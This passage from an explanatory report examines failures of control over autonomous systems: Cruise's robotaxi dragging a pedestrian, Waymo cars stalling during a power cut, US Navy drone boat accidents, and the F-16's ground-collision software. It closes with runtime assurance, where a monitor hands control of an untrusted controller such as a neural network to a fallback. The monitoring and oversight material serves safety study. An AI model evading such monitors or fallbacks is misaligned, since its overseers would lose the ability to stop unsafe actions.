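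The ratings matched the measurements much less well across the whole experiment. The researchers had predicted 15 relationships between a rating and a measurement, and the data supported only one, that drivers felt less understood when they and the car pushed against each other more. They had expected drivers who reacted faster to feel more in control, but slower reactions went with a stronger feeling of control.

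Shared control produced both faster reactions and higher ratings of control, which doesn't fit the possible explanation that drivers who felt in control became complacent and reacted late. The researchers suggest instead that a driver who reacts late has to make a larger correction, which may feel more like control than a small one, in which case a driver could feel most in control just after nearly losing it.

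This result could also be a coincidence. Its p-value was 0.014, and if none of the 15 relationships were real and the tests were independent, there would be a 19% chance of at least one result that strong. The same calculation gives about 1.5% for the link between conflict and feeling understood, whose p-value was 0.001, so that finding is more secure. However, the car followed a prerecorded path and never adapted to the driver, so drivers may feel better understood simply because a car resists the wheel less.

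Drivers felt responsible in both modes, perhaps because the researchers had told them they might need to intervene. The researchers worry that people may accept responsibility for a car even when its design limits their ability to prevent a crash. Such a driver might appear to satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition by accepting responsibility, but lack the understanding that the condition also requires.

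The experiment provides little evidence about safety drivers on long shifts, since each drive lasted under two minutes and participants knew that failures could occur. It also can't show how these designs would perform on a real road, where drivers risk injury and can brake. The researchers present it mainly as a test of their method. Still, it gives a reason not to use drivers' ratings alone as evidence of control.

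### The Cruise car that moved after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran cars with nobody on board to take over and nobody watching each one continuously. Contractors at a centre in Arizona, some 700 miles from San Francisco, could connect to a car by video and audio. After the crash of 2 October 2023, Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine Cruise's dealings with regulators, while Exponent, an engineering consultancy, looked for the technical causes. Philip Koopman, a computer engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined the timelines from both investigations in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024).

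A woman was crossing a junction against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way, and she stopped in front of a Nissan. The Cruise car was in the next lane and had been tracking her for more than half a minute. The paths it predicted for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but Cruise's software did not account for collisions between other road users.

The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path. By then the software was tracking her only intermittently. Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her by braking when she entered its lane, 0.78 seconds before impact. Instead it sped up slightly, began its emergency response about half a second later and hit her at 18.6 mph.

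| Seconds after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman, but the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, with the woman underneath |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect; the car is already moving |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a response that slows the car |
| 8.8 | The car stops after dragging her about 20 feet |

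After a collision, the software's two main responses were to pull the car over out of traffic or to stop it where it was. According to a recall document published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the choice depended on what the car had hit, which part of it was involved and how severe the collision seemed. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports Exponent's finding that the software failed to locate the woman, misidentified the part of the car that had hit her and had the car's position wrong, and therefore chose to pull over.

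The problem arose partly because the car's body blocked its lidar's view of the area close to the bumper. But a wide-angle side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without identifying them as part of a person. When her body resisted the car's movement, a front wheel spun. The software treated the spin as a problem with the car's ability to move, so it slowed the car. Otherwise the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

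Engineers call the stop the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that, despite the name, this means only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, and that getting there may be dangerous. In his view, a car that has hit something should wait for remote staff before moving again. Exponent likewise concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and investigated before driving on.

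Remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging under Cruise's arrangement. They connected within five seconds, but the car had begun moving again 0.05 seconds after it stopped. An operator who began responding at impact and took the nine seconds estimated in the first section would have sent an effective command after the car's final stop. Requiring the car to stay still would have given remote staff time to respond without faster people or a faster link.

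However, robotaxis that stopped in traffic had already blocked streets and emergency vehicles in San Francisco, and the city had complained. Koopman suspects this pressure encouraged Cruise to move cars out of the way quickly. He thinks a brief wait is still justified after a collision, when the car may have poor information about what is around and underneath it.

### What Cruise's staff knew

Cruise had evidence of the dragging within seconds, but most of the people responsible for responding to the crash learned of the dragging hours later. In a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, Quinn Emanuel traced how the information spread.

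| Time | What Cruise had or did |
|---|---|
| 9:29 p.m. | Remote staff connect during the movement |
| 9:32 p.m. | The car sends a 14-second video that ends before the dragging |
| 9:49 p.m. | The incident team classifies the crash as minor |
| About 10:17 p.m. | Contractors at the scene find blood and skin some distance behind the car |
| 11:31 p.m. | Cruise reclassifies the crash as major |
| 2:14 a.m. | The full 45-second video becomes available, but nobody gets a notification |
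| 3:45 a.m. | A director tells colleagues that the car moved with the woman underneath |
| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 people attend a meeting that discusses the movement |
| 6:28 a.m. | Staff receive a notification that the car's data, including the full video, is ready |

It is unclear how much the remote staff understood. Notes from Cruise's interviews more than a week later record that one had seen the woman on the car's bonnet and heard bumps, while another had seen the car "already pulling over to the side". Koopman infers that the team knew about the dragging almost at once. The notes show that its members saw the collision and the movement, but do not necessarily show that they realised the woman was underneath. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person.

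The law firm found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew of the dragging that night. It also found no employee who had looked at the remote centre's data before the director who raised the alarm at 3:45 a.m. Koopman warns that this second finding is easy to misread, because the remote staff were contractors, not employees. The distinction may matter in law, but the contractors were working for Cruise and had relevant evidence.

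Senior staff were also preoccupied with early news reports that blamed their car for the crash and omitted the Nissan. They told journalists that the Cruise car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman, though it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second. Some staff kept giving journalists the same statement on 3 October after Cruise's leaders had learned about the dragging.

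That day Cruise tried to show the full video to federal and state regulators, but poor internet connections interrupted it. Staff did not mention the dragging aloud because they expected regulators to see it in the video. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they had meant to mislead regulators, though it condemned their approach. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff.

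Quinn Emanuel worked for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, notes that the report contains nothing about GM's internal discussions. Koopman recommends assuming that both investigations present the facts as favourably to Cruise as they can. The timings of the car's movements come from recorded data instead of memory, so they are probably more reliable than the accounts of who understood what.

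### Waymo's queue for answers

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but a car could also request that a person confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests arrived together that staff fell behind. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that some cars stopped in the middle of a ride.

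The San Francisco County Transportation Authority published a more detailed account after a city hearing in March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars had stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, and people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. At least three cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut.

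A company with enough remote staff for a normal day can have far too few when many cars need help for the same reason. In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, ten people answer requests, each answer takes half a minute, and the cars wait until they get one. If all 1,000 cars asked for help at once, the last would wait 50 minutes for its answer.

| | Normal day | Power cut | Power cut, fewer requests |
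|---|---|---|---|
| Driving time between requests | 2 hours | 5 minutes | 1 hour |
| Staff needed to keep up | 5 | 91 | 9 |
| Typical wait with ten staff | Almost none | About 45 minutes | A few seconds |
| Cars standing still | Very few | About 900 | Few |

In the power cut, ten people can answer only 20 requests a minute. The 1,000 cars share those answers, so each car receives one every 50 minutes. It drives for five of those minutes and spends the other 45 waiting for an answer or getting one. The company has twice the staff it needs on a normal day but about a ninth of what it needs in the power cut.

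Averages from normal days hide this because they treat each car's need for help as mostly unrelated to the others'. A power cut gives many cars the same problem at once. Traffic can make it worse, since a stalled car may block others and lead to more requests for help. Waymo's crews must also get through that traffic if they have to move a car by hand.

Whether Waymo had lost control depends on whether control means predictable behavior, the ability to direct the fleet, or timely help for each car. A car waiting for confirmation was behaving predictably, as programmed, so a passer-by who assumed that its software had crashed might have been wrong. Waymo could also still give the fleet general orders. It paused the service, told cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. But it could not answer every waiting car in time.

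The Cruise car created danger by moving before a person could check what had happened. The Waymo cars show that waiting for a person can also be dangerous, particularly to people outside the car. A stop is safe only if the car is in a suitable place and help arrives soon enough.

### What changed in 2026

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was small. After the power cut, it decided to give its cars more information about regional outages so they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". Smart Cities Dive reported in January 2026 that the company was making this change across its fleet. At the March hearing, Waymo also described other changes to its driving software, more training for its emergency hotline staff, and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first.

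Fewer requests would shorten the queue, as in the last column of the table, but people would also check fewer of the software's choices. The benefit depends on how often those checks had corrected a mistake, and Waymo's account does not include that figure. If staff had approved every plan, the requests only caused delays. If 1% of 7,000 crossings had needed correction, removing the checks would have allowed 70 mistakes in a day, though some might have been harmless. Waymo would therefore need to measure the quality of the software's choices as well as the length of the queue.

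Waymo declined to tell city officials how many remote operators it had for each car on the road, when it would increase their capacity, or how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic. Without these figures, outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above with real numbers. The city also complained that Waymo had responded too slowly to emergency services, taking almost an hour in one case. Officials and the company agreed that firefighters and police should not have to remove Waymo's cars.

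The hearing led mainly to requests rather than new rules. City officials asked Waymo to work with local agencies on emergency communication and plans, using a federal grant. They also expected it to follow AB 1777, a state law that lets authorities electronically mark off an emergency scene so that driverless cars stay away. This doesn't require a remote operator to respond to each car, but it works only if the cars receive the message and can still leave the area.

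In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Koopman says regulators should now demand proof that the cars could handle an earthquake. This would be a harder test than a power cut because an earthquake could damage roads and the mobile network together, so cars might face unfamiliar obstacles while unable to reach anyone who could help. Neither the December failure nor the cars' crossing of 7,000 dark signals shows how well they would cope.

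### The incidents in proportion

By the time of the power cut, Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. Waymo says its cars improve road safety, but it has a commercial interest in that claim, and mileage alone doesn't give a crash rate. *Linking Behaviour and Perception* also cites evidence that early driverless services have reduced certain kinds of crash. Three incidents chosen because something went wrong can't show that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers.

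Cruise's cars had driven over five million miles before their first pedestrian injury. Kyle Vogt, the company's chief executive, called the crash an extremely rare "edge case" and decided the day after it to keep the cars on the road. In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars, according to NHTSA. The company estimated that without the fix, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*.

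If that estimate was right, Cruise had between a 5% and a 39% chance of seeing at least one such collision in its first five million miles. The crash is consistent with the estimate but does little to confirm it. A fleet that drove 100 million miles with the same fault would have between one and ten such collisions on average. An event can therefore be too rare for a small company to find in testing but almost certain to occur once its fleet grows.

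Past crashes may also give little warning of new kinds of failure. Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the Uber car. Those records could show a problem with rear-end collisions, for example, but not that the software discarded its record of a pedestrian's path whenever it reclassified her.

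Crash rates also leave out most of what went wrong in the power cut. If a car stops at a dark junction and delays an ambulance for 40 minutes without hitting anyone, the delay doesn't count as a crash. To count such failures, a city would need to know where each car stopped, for how long and whom it delayed.

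## The US Navy's drone boat tests of 2025

Three US Navy exercises with small crewless boats went wrong between May and July 2025. In May about 30 boats stopped and rejected commands. In June a boat under tow started its engine and capsized the boat towing it, and in July one boat broke down and another ran over it. Several companies had supplied the boats' control equipment, so a person watching a boat might not know which part of the system was controlling it.

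The Pentagon's $1 billion Replicator programme, launched in 2023, was supposed to deliver thousands of air and sea drones by August 2025. Reuters reported that the Navy had committed at least $160 million to BlackSea Technologies, which builds the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot speedboat. Ukraine had already used sea drones to cripple Russia's Black Sea Fleet, but those drones cost about $250,000 each and people steer most of them by remote control. The US wanted boats that could move in swarms without human commands, at up to a few million dollars each.

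### What the evidence shows

The boats in the May exercise ran Lattice, autonomy software made by the defence company Anduril, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*. As the Navy tried to launch them, they rejected their inputs and automatically idled, becoming a potential hazard to other vessels. Crews worked until 9 a.m. the next day to tow them ashore.

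The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. But the Journal saw a routine follow-up report in which four sailors accused Anduril of misguiding the military. They warned of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless somebody corrected the software configuration immediately. Their report is better evidence of what alarmed them than of who was at fault. When Reuters asked Anduril about other test failures that November, a spokesperson called them "isolated examples" among hundreds of tests. The company then published a blog post acknowledging testing problems with Lattice too.

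The Navy has said more about the June accident. In DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*, a Navy spokesperson said that it happened at about 3:28 p.m. on 23 June, while a support boat was towing a crewless boat out of Channel Islands Harbor in California. The crewless boat received "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention. The spokesperson would not confirm that the crewless boat was a GARC, or say whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command.

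Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, quoted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled until the boats were* (2026), gives a much fuller account. The boat was a GARC running software from the defence contractor L3Harris. It sped off while still tied to the towboat, then crossed back and forth in front of it until the towboat capsized. The GARC then turned and came at speed towards the towboat's captain, who was in the water. Another captain put his boat between them, and a third pulled the man out. All this took three minutes. Manson writes that a safety investigation traced the accident to an operator on the dock, who had mistakenly sent a message that disabled a safety lock. L3Harris replied that the operator did not work for the company.

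Reuters obtained video of the July collision and verified it by matching the landscape and the name GARC-096 on one of the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes a grey boat adrift and a black one approaching fast from its starboard side. The black boat hits a wave, rides up over the grey boat's foredeck and seems to continue on its course. The grey boat looks like a Corsair, made by BlackSea's rival Saronic.

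The video can't show why the Corsair had stopped, or whether a person or software was steering the GARC. Reuters' sources said the Corsair had stalled and officials were trying to fix a software glitch when the GARC hit it. An unnamed person with direct knowledge blamed both the June and July incidents on software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software.

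Two other people told Reuters that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had since paused a nearly $20 million contract with L3Harris. Reuters does not say which software either boat was using, so the pause does not show that L3Harris software caused the collision. The Navy, Saronic and BlackSea declined to comment on the incidents. L3Harris would not discuss the contract but said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Pentagon did not answer questions about the causes and described its testing as "competitive and iterative".

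### Three layers and eight combinations

A boat of this kind has three layers of control. Its own controller works the throttle and steering. An autonomy program, often from another supplier, decides where the boat should go. A person at a console, ashore or on another vessel, sets the task and can change the mode.

The Pentagon bought these layers separately. DefenseScoop reported that the Defense Innovation Unit chose L3Harris, Anduril and Swarm Aero in November 2024 to provide software for coordinating drones. L3Harris was also to supply a user interface and fit the systems together, according to Army Technology's *US DIU awards software contracts for Replicator initiative*. The Navy's standards make a similar division. Slides from its drone boat office, PEO USC (2024), limit the autonomy standard to what is on board the vehicle and leave the operator's control system to a separate project.

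This arrangement lets the Navy change one supplier without replacing everything else. At the harbour in June, it was testing L3Harris's and Anduril's software on the same model of boat. But each layer needs its own record of who is in command, and the layers must exchange messages to keep those records consistent. If each of three layers can be set to "manual" or "autonomous", there are eight combinations, and in six of them the settings don't all match.

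Such a disagreement can start with one lost message. Suppose an operator switches autonomy off and the console immediately shows "manual", but the command never reaches the boat. The console is then displaying what the operator ordered instead of what the boat is doing. A safer console would show only the mode the boat last reported, with the time of that report, and change to "unknown" when the report was too old.

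A mismatch can also leave nobody in command of a boat. If the console is set to "manual" but the boat's controller accepts orders only from the autonomy program, the boat will reject the operator's commands. This would look much like the May exercise, and the sailors did ask for a corrected configuration, but the Journal's account doesn't establish that a mismatch was the cause.

### The towing accident as a control problem

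Engineers use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to study accidents that can happen even when no part has broken. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI Systems* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) explains that, in STPA, a system has safety constraints, which are limits it must stay within, and a controller that is supposed to keep it within them. If the system leaves those limits, the controller has lost control, even if every component behaved as its designers intended.

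An analyst first identifies the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. In the harbour, the loss would be an injury or a sunken boat, and the hazard is a towed boat that produces its own thrust. The constraint is that the engine must produce no thrust while the towline is attached.

The analyst then draws the control structure. In a simplified version for the GARC, the dock operator sends the boat messages that can release its lock and change its mode. The autonomy program receives sensor readings of nearby objects and sets a speed and heading, which the boat's controller turns into throttle and steering. The boat's movement changes the sensor readings, and the loop repeats. The towboat is tied to the GARC by a rope, but its captain has no access to the GARC's controls.

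The next table lists unsafe commands. A command can be unsafe because someone gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or continues it for too long or not long enough. The right-hand column follows Manson's account.

| Source of the command | What would be unsafe under tow | What happened in June |
|---|---|---|
| Dock operator | Releasing the lock | The operator released it by mistake |
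| Dock operator | Sending a stop command late or not at all | Unknown |
| Autonomy program | Ordering the boat to move away from nearby objects | It did so |
| Boat's controller | Passing engine commands on | It did so |
| Towboat captain | Sending no stop command | The captain had no means of sending one |

The last step is to work out what could have caused each unsafe command. L3Harris's software had a rule to keep the boat 80 metres from every other object. This is a sensible precaution at sea, but if the towline was, say, 20 metres long, the GARC could never get 80 metres from the towboat, however hard it pulled. A boat straining at the end of a rope may well swing from side to side, as this one did. The rule does not explain why the GARC then came back towards the towboat, and Manson says the reason remains unclear.

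The people involved were also wrong about the boat's state. The captain had good reason to think its engine was in neutral and its autonomy off, because that was the plan. The dock operator presumably thought the lock was still on. A confirmation on the dock that the lock was off, and a sign on the boat that the captain could see, could have corrected them. After the accident, the boats were given a prominent display of their current mode and a physical button to block accidental commands.

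This explanation doesn't account for what switched the boat into autonomy mode. The lock was meant to prevent that change, so releasing it should only have made the change possible. One message may have both released the lock and switched the mode, or the autonomy program may already have been waiting to start. The communication breakdown that Reuters' source described would fit the second possibility, but the source gave no details. If the program starts by itself whenever the lock is released, the new button only postpones the problem until somebody presses it.

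Neither change gives the towboat captain a way to stop the engine. The Navy said it was also adding safety procedures but did not describe them. A stop switch on the towboat that acted directly on the drone boat's controller would have let the captain, who was in the most danger, stop the engine without knowing which layer was in control.

STPA looks more useful after an accident than it would have beforehand, because it lists what could go wrong but not how likely each problem is. Before the accident, a team would have had to pick this mistake out of a great many others. Barrett and colleagues also limit their framework to a simple system. They have not yet fully addressed systems that people and software control jointly, or that have no single controller, and the GARC in the harbour arguably fit both descriptions.

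### When stopping is the wrong answer

The GARC in June should have cut its engine, but the boats in May became a hazard by doing roughly that. Unlike a stopped car with its brakes on, an idling boat drifts. A one-knot current would carry it ten nautical miles in ten hours, and a ship's crew might not see a small, dark boat at night.

Stopping is reasonable in open water with little traffic and a crew nearby to collect the boat, but not in a shipping lane or upwind of rocks. In a war, an enemy could tow the stopped boat away. A designer could instead have the boat hold its position under power or follow a programmed route home, as many aircraft do when they lose their link. But both require working software, and the boat may be stopping because its software has failed.

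The July collision adds another condition, that everyone nearby must know a boat has stopped. If the GARC was doing 22 knots, the speed at which BlackSea states the boat's range, it would have covered about 100 metres in the nine seconds the remote operator in the first section needed to respond. The staff who might have noticed the danger may have been busy with the stalled boat.

One remedy would be to slow every boat as soon as any of them stops unexpectedly. At 5 knots, a boat travels only 23 metres in the same nine seconds. But the interruptions would be frequent. If each of 30 boats stalls once in 100 hours on average, the whole group must slow down about every three hours and twenty minutes. Stopping all the boats would be worse, because it would recreate the situation in May.

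### Into combat

Despite these failures, the Pentagon confirmed in March 2026 that GARCs were patrolling as part of the campaign against Iran. They had logged more than 450 hours and 2,200 nautical miles, according to Reuters' *US Deploys Uncrewed Drone Boats In Conflict With Iran*. That is an average of about 5 knots, so they probably did little high-speed manoeuvring. The Pentagon's figures don't show how often a person had to step in. A source told Reuters that another GARC had recently become inoperable in a failed test in the Middle East. The Pentagon's spokesman declined to comment on the setbacks.

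In July 2026 three Corsairs struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base, the first American sea drone attack in combat. Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that a GARC also took part in sinking an old warship off Hawaii on 17 July. The previous summer, by Manson's account, Replicator's creators were not yet comfortable putting live ammunition on a crewless boat.

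It is less clear whether the Navy has solved the problem of who is in command. Three boats attacking a fixed target need far less coordination than a swarm, and operators can still drive a GARC by hand. Meanwhile, suppliers continue to combine their systems. In 2026, Anduril showed Lattice on another company's 30-foot boat (Defense Daily, *Anduril Pitches Lattice For Port Defense, Demonstrates Sea Integration At BlueTide*). That September, the Navy ordered 30 medium-sized drone ships (Trevithick, 2026, *Navy Orders 30 Drone Ships To Finally Advance Its 'Medium' Uncrewed Vessel Ambitions*).

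### How test failures become known

Most of what the public knows about the 2025 tests comes from leaks: a video, accounts from unnamed sources and a follow-up report that reached a newspaper. Even when the Navy made a statement about the June accident, it was responding to a reporter whose sources had already described what happened.

Failures of the V-BAT, a military drone aircraft made by Shield AI, became public in much the same way. In June 2026 Reuters reported more than 50 crashes in 18 months, based on interviews with 21 former employees, executives and investors, a whistleblower's complaint, and videos. According to fire records, one crash burned more than 40 acres of Texas grassland. Shield AI said its customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025. The two figures may both be right, because Reuters counted crashes in the company's own fleet of about 200 aircraft.

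The whistleblower also alleged that Shield AI had altered its mishap reports, and had told the Greek military that a V-BAT was flying autonomously when a person was piloting it. The company says the claims lack merit. A customer could not have told whether a person was piloting the aircraft just by watching it fly, and would have needed a log showing where each command came from.

It is also hard to estimate from leaks how often such tests fail, because reporters hear about the failures that alarm somebody enough to talk but seldom learn how many tests went well. The three known failures would mean a failure rate of 10% if the Navy ran 30 comparable boat exercises in 2025, or 1% if it ran 300. Any failures that nobody leaked would make the rate higher.

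## The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system

In most of the cases so far, people had to judge from a screen or by eye whether a machine was still under control. American F-16 fighters carry software, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), that replaces part of this judgement with a calculation. It continually works out whether the aircraft can still avoid the ground, and takes over from the pilot just before it would be too late to do so.

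In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The turn became a dive, and the F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds, as Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) recount in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. The instructor, flying another jet, radioed "two recover" three times. At about the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the student's aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

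The instructor learned only after the flight, from a recording of the cockpit display, whether the software or the student had saved the jet, Shapiro writes in *Point of Recovery*. Auto GCAS calculates only whether the aircraft can still miss the ground. It does not check whether the pilot is awake, so its result is the same whether the pilot has fainted, lost track of which way is up or become absorbed in a target.

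### How the software decides

A simple ground alarm would extend the aircraft's present path and go off if that path met the ground. But F-16 pilots often dive towards the ground on purpose, for instance to fire at a target, so such an alarm would be wrong most of the time. Auto GCAS tests the escape instead. Hook, Prosser and Skoog (2017), in *Ground collision avoidance system (iGCAS)*, a NASA patent on a related system, divide the work into software modules that follow much the same order:

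1. The computer establishes the aircraft's position, speed and attitude from GPS and other navigation sensors.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would fly if a recovery began now. On the F-16 the recovery is always the same: roll the wings level, then pull up at 5g.
3. It looks up the height of the ground along that path in a stored terrain map and adds a safety margin.
4. If the recovery path clears the ground, the computer leaves the pilot alone and repeats the calculation with new readings. As the path comes close to touching the raised terrain, it warns the pilot, and if the pilot does nothing, it flies the recovery.
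5. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is on course to clear the ground, then gives control back.

Engineers measure the remaining margin as "time available", which reaches zero when a recovery begun immediately would just scrape the ground. To decide how late the software should act, researchers in 1995 had pilots fly towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on those tests, the designers count an activation as justified if less than 1.5 seconds remain, because an alert pilot would already have acted. In the Arizona dive, the aircraft was losing more than 900 feet a second on average, so 1.5 seconds was more than 1,350 feet.

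Waiting this long also avoids many of the false alarms that a monitor for rare events tends to raise. A monitor that acts early must rely on a prediction of what the pilot will do next. With 1.5 seconds left, there is little uncertainty, because hardly any attentive pilot would still be diving. However, waiting also leaves nobody time to check the software's decision.

### Preventing collisions comes third

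The designers set three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. To do no harm, the automatic recovery must not injure the pilot or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot can interrupt it. The software must also stay off if any system it depends on has failed. Otherwise, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the jet upside down and pull it into the ground. To avoid interfering, the software stays off during landings, and pilots can disable it or choose smaller safety margins for flying low.

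The system's design priorities rank preventing collisions last because pilots might otherwise have switched it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough. Repeated false recoveries could also distract or disorient a pilot, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction*. Hobbs and colleagues compare this with lift doors, which should err towards false alarms. A door that reopens for no reason delays somebody by a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to keep it from closing on a person.

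Civil aviation has the same difficulty. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) report in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, written for the FAA, that pilots of small aircraft often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off needlessly. In 53 test flights, their experimental system for light aircraft avoided the ground in recreations of real crashes, but the tests also revealed critical deficiencies in its software. Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2g and so need more room to avoid the ground, though the tests suggest that a choice of several escape paths can partly make up for this. Boeing and Airbus told Aviation Today (2018) that they had no plans to fit such a system to airliners in the near future.

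### Tests, saves and crashes

Engineers at the Air Force Research Laboratory had a working system by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. In 2003 Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the study behind that decision. The study listed accidents but not hours flown, so nobody could calculate an accident rate. Mapes added the hours and concluded that most deaths in fighter aircraft happened because pilots reacted too late or were incapacitated, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

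According to Shapiro, flight tests of the modern version ended in 2010, after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported about 1,600 recoveries in 141 flight hours and said the last flight was over Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada. The Air Force began fitting the software to its F-16s in September 2014. The software made its first save that November, when it pulled a pilot out of a steep strafing dive, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

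The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest Air Force figures, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved. *Auto GCAS*, from Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli branch repeated Lockheed Martin's figures on 2 December 2026 when she announced that Israel's F-16s would also get the system (JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*). The system has made about one save a year across more than 600 equipped aircraft. Both pilot counts already exceed the 10 lives the Air Force had expected it to save over the F-16's remaining service.

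Counting a save requires a judgement about what would have happened without the system. In the Arizona case, Lockheed Martin says, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder himself. But the software acts so late that few of the saved pilots would have recovered without it. The laboratory also claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes in which a pilot flies a sound F-16 into the ground. That claim is harder to assess, because a count of saves leaves out equipped aircraft that crashed anyway.

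Some F-16s crashed before they had the system. On 6 November 2014, two months into the refit, pilot Matthew LaCourse became disoriented during intercept training and flew into the Gulf of Mexico (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spatial Disorientation Led to Fatal F-16 Crash*).

Two later crashes, both after navigation failures, show a deeper limit. In December 2020, Captain Durwood Jones lost reliable GPS shortly after taking off on a night training flight and tried to realign his inertial navigation system, which tracks the aircraft's own movements. He became disoriented in cloud, crashed in a forest in Michigan and died, according to Air Combat Command's *ACC releases Accident Investigation Board Report for F-16 Crash in the Hiawatha*. In December 2023, an F-16 off South Korea lost its combined GPS and inertial unit in bad weather (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure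 in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea*, 2024). The backup instrument showed the nose high while the aircraft kept losing height (Defense News' *Here's what caused an Air Force F-16 jet crash off South Korea*, 2024). The pilot ejected safely.

Air Combat Command's summary of the Michigan crash does not mention Auto GCAS. But in both cases the aircraft had lost information that the software needs, so if the software was installed, the "do no harm" rule should have kept it off. This is a weakness of the ranking, because the same navigation failure that disorients a pilot can also disable the protection against disorientation.

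### Runtime assurance

Auto GCAS is an example of runtime assurance, in which an untrusted controller, one that nobody has fully verified, runs the machine until a simpler monitor switches control to a trusted fallback. In the F-16, the untrusted controller is the pilot. It could equally be a neural network, because the monitor uses only the machine's state and the command, regardless of how the controller chose it. Engineers can therefore replace the controller without verifying the safety mechanism again.

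The best-known design is the Simplex architecture. *Certified Control* (2021) describes a version for cars in which a high-performance controller and a conservative one run in parallel. The conservative controller takes over before the car leaves the "recovery region", from which that controller can always bring the car back to safety. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the fallback is safe. In their simulations, neural networks kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands.

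The central idea is the recoverable set, which contains every state from which the fallback keeps the system safe. This is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but no brakes can save it. If *C* is the set of states without a collision, the recoverable set is

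*R* = { *x* : φ(*s*; *x*) is in *C* for every *s* ≥ 0 }

*x* is the vehicle's present state, including its position and speed, and φ(*s*; *x*) is the state it will reach after *s* seconds under the fallback. The condition covers all future time, so the fallback has to end in something the vehicle can keep doing indefinitely. For example, a car can stand still in a safe place, and an aeroplane can circle until its fuel runs low.

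The set is easy to calculate for a vehicle heading straight for a wall. Suppose it moves at speed *v*, and its brakes take effect *t* seconds after the monitor decides to switch. It covers a distance *vt* during the delay. The brakes then reduce its speed by *a* every second, so it takes *v*/*a* seconds to stop. Its average speed while braking is *v*/2, which gives a braking distance of *v*²/2*a*. The vehicle is recoverable if the distance left, *d*, satisfies

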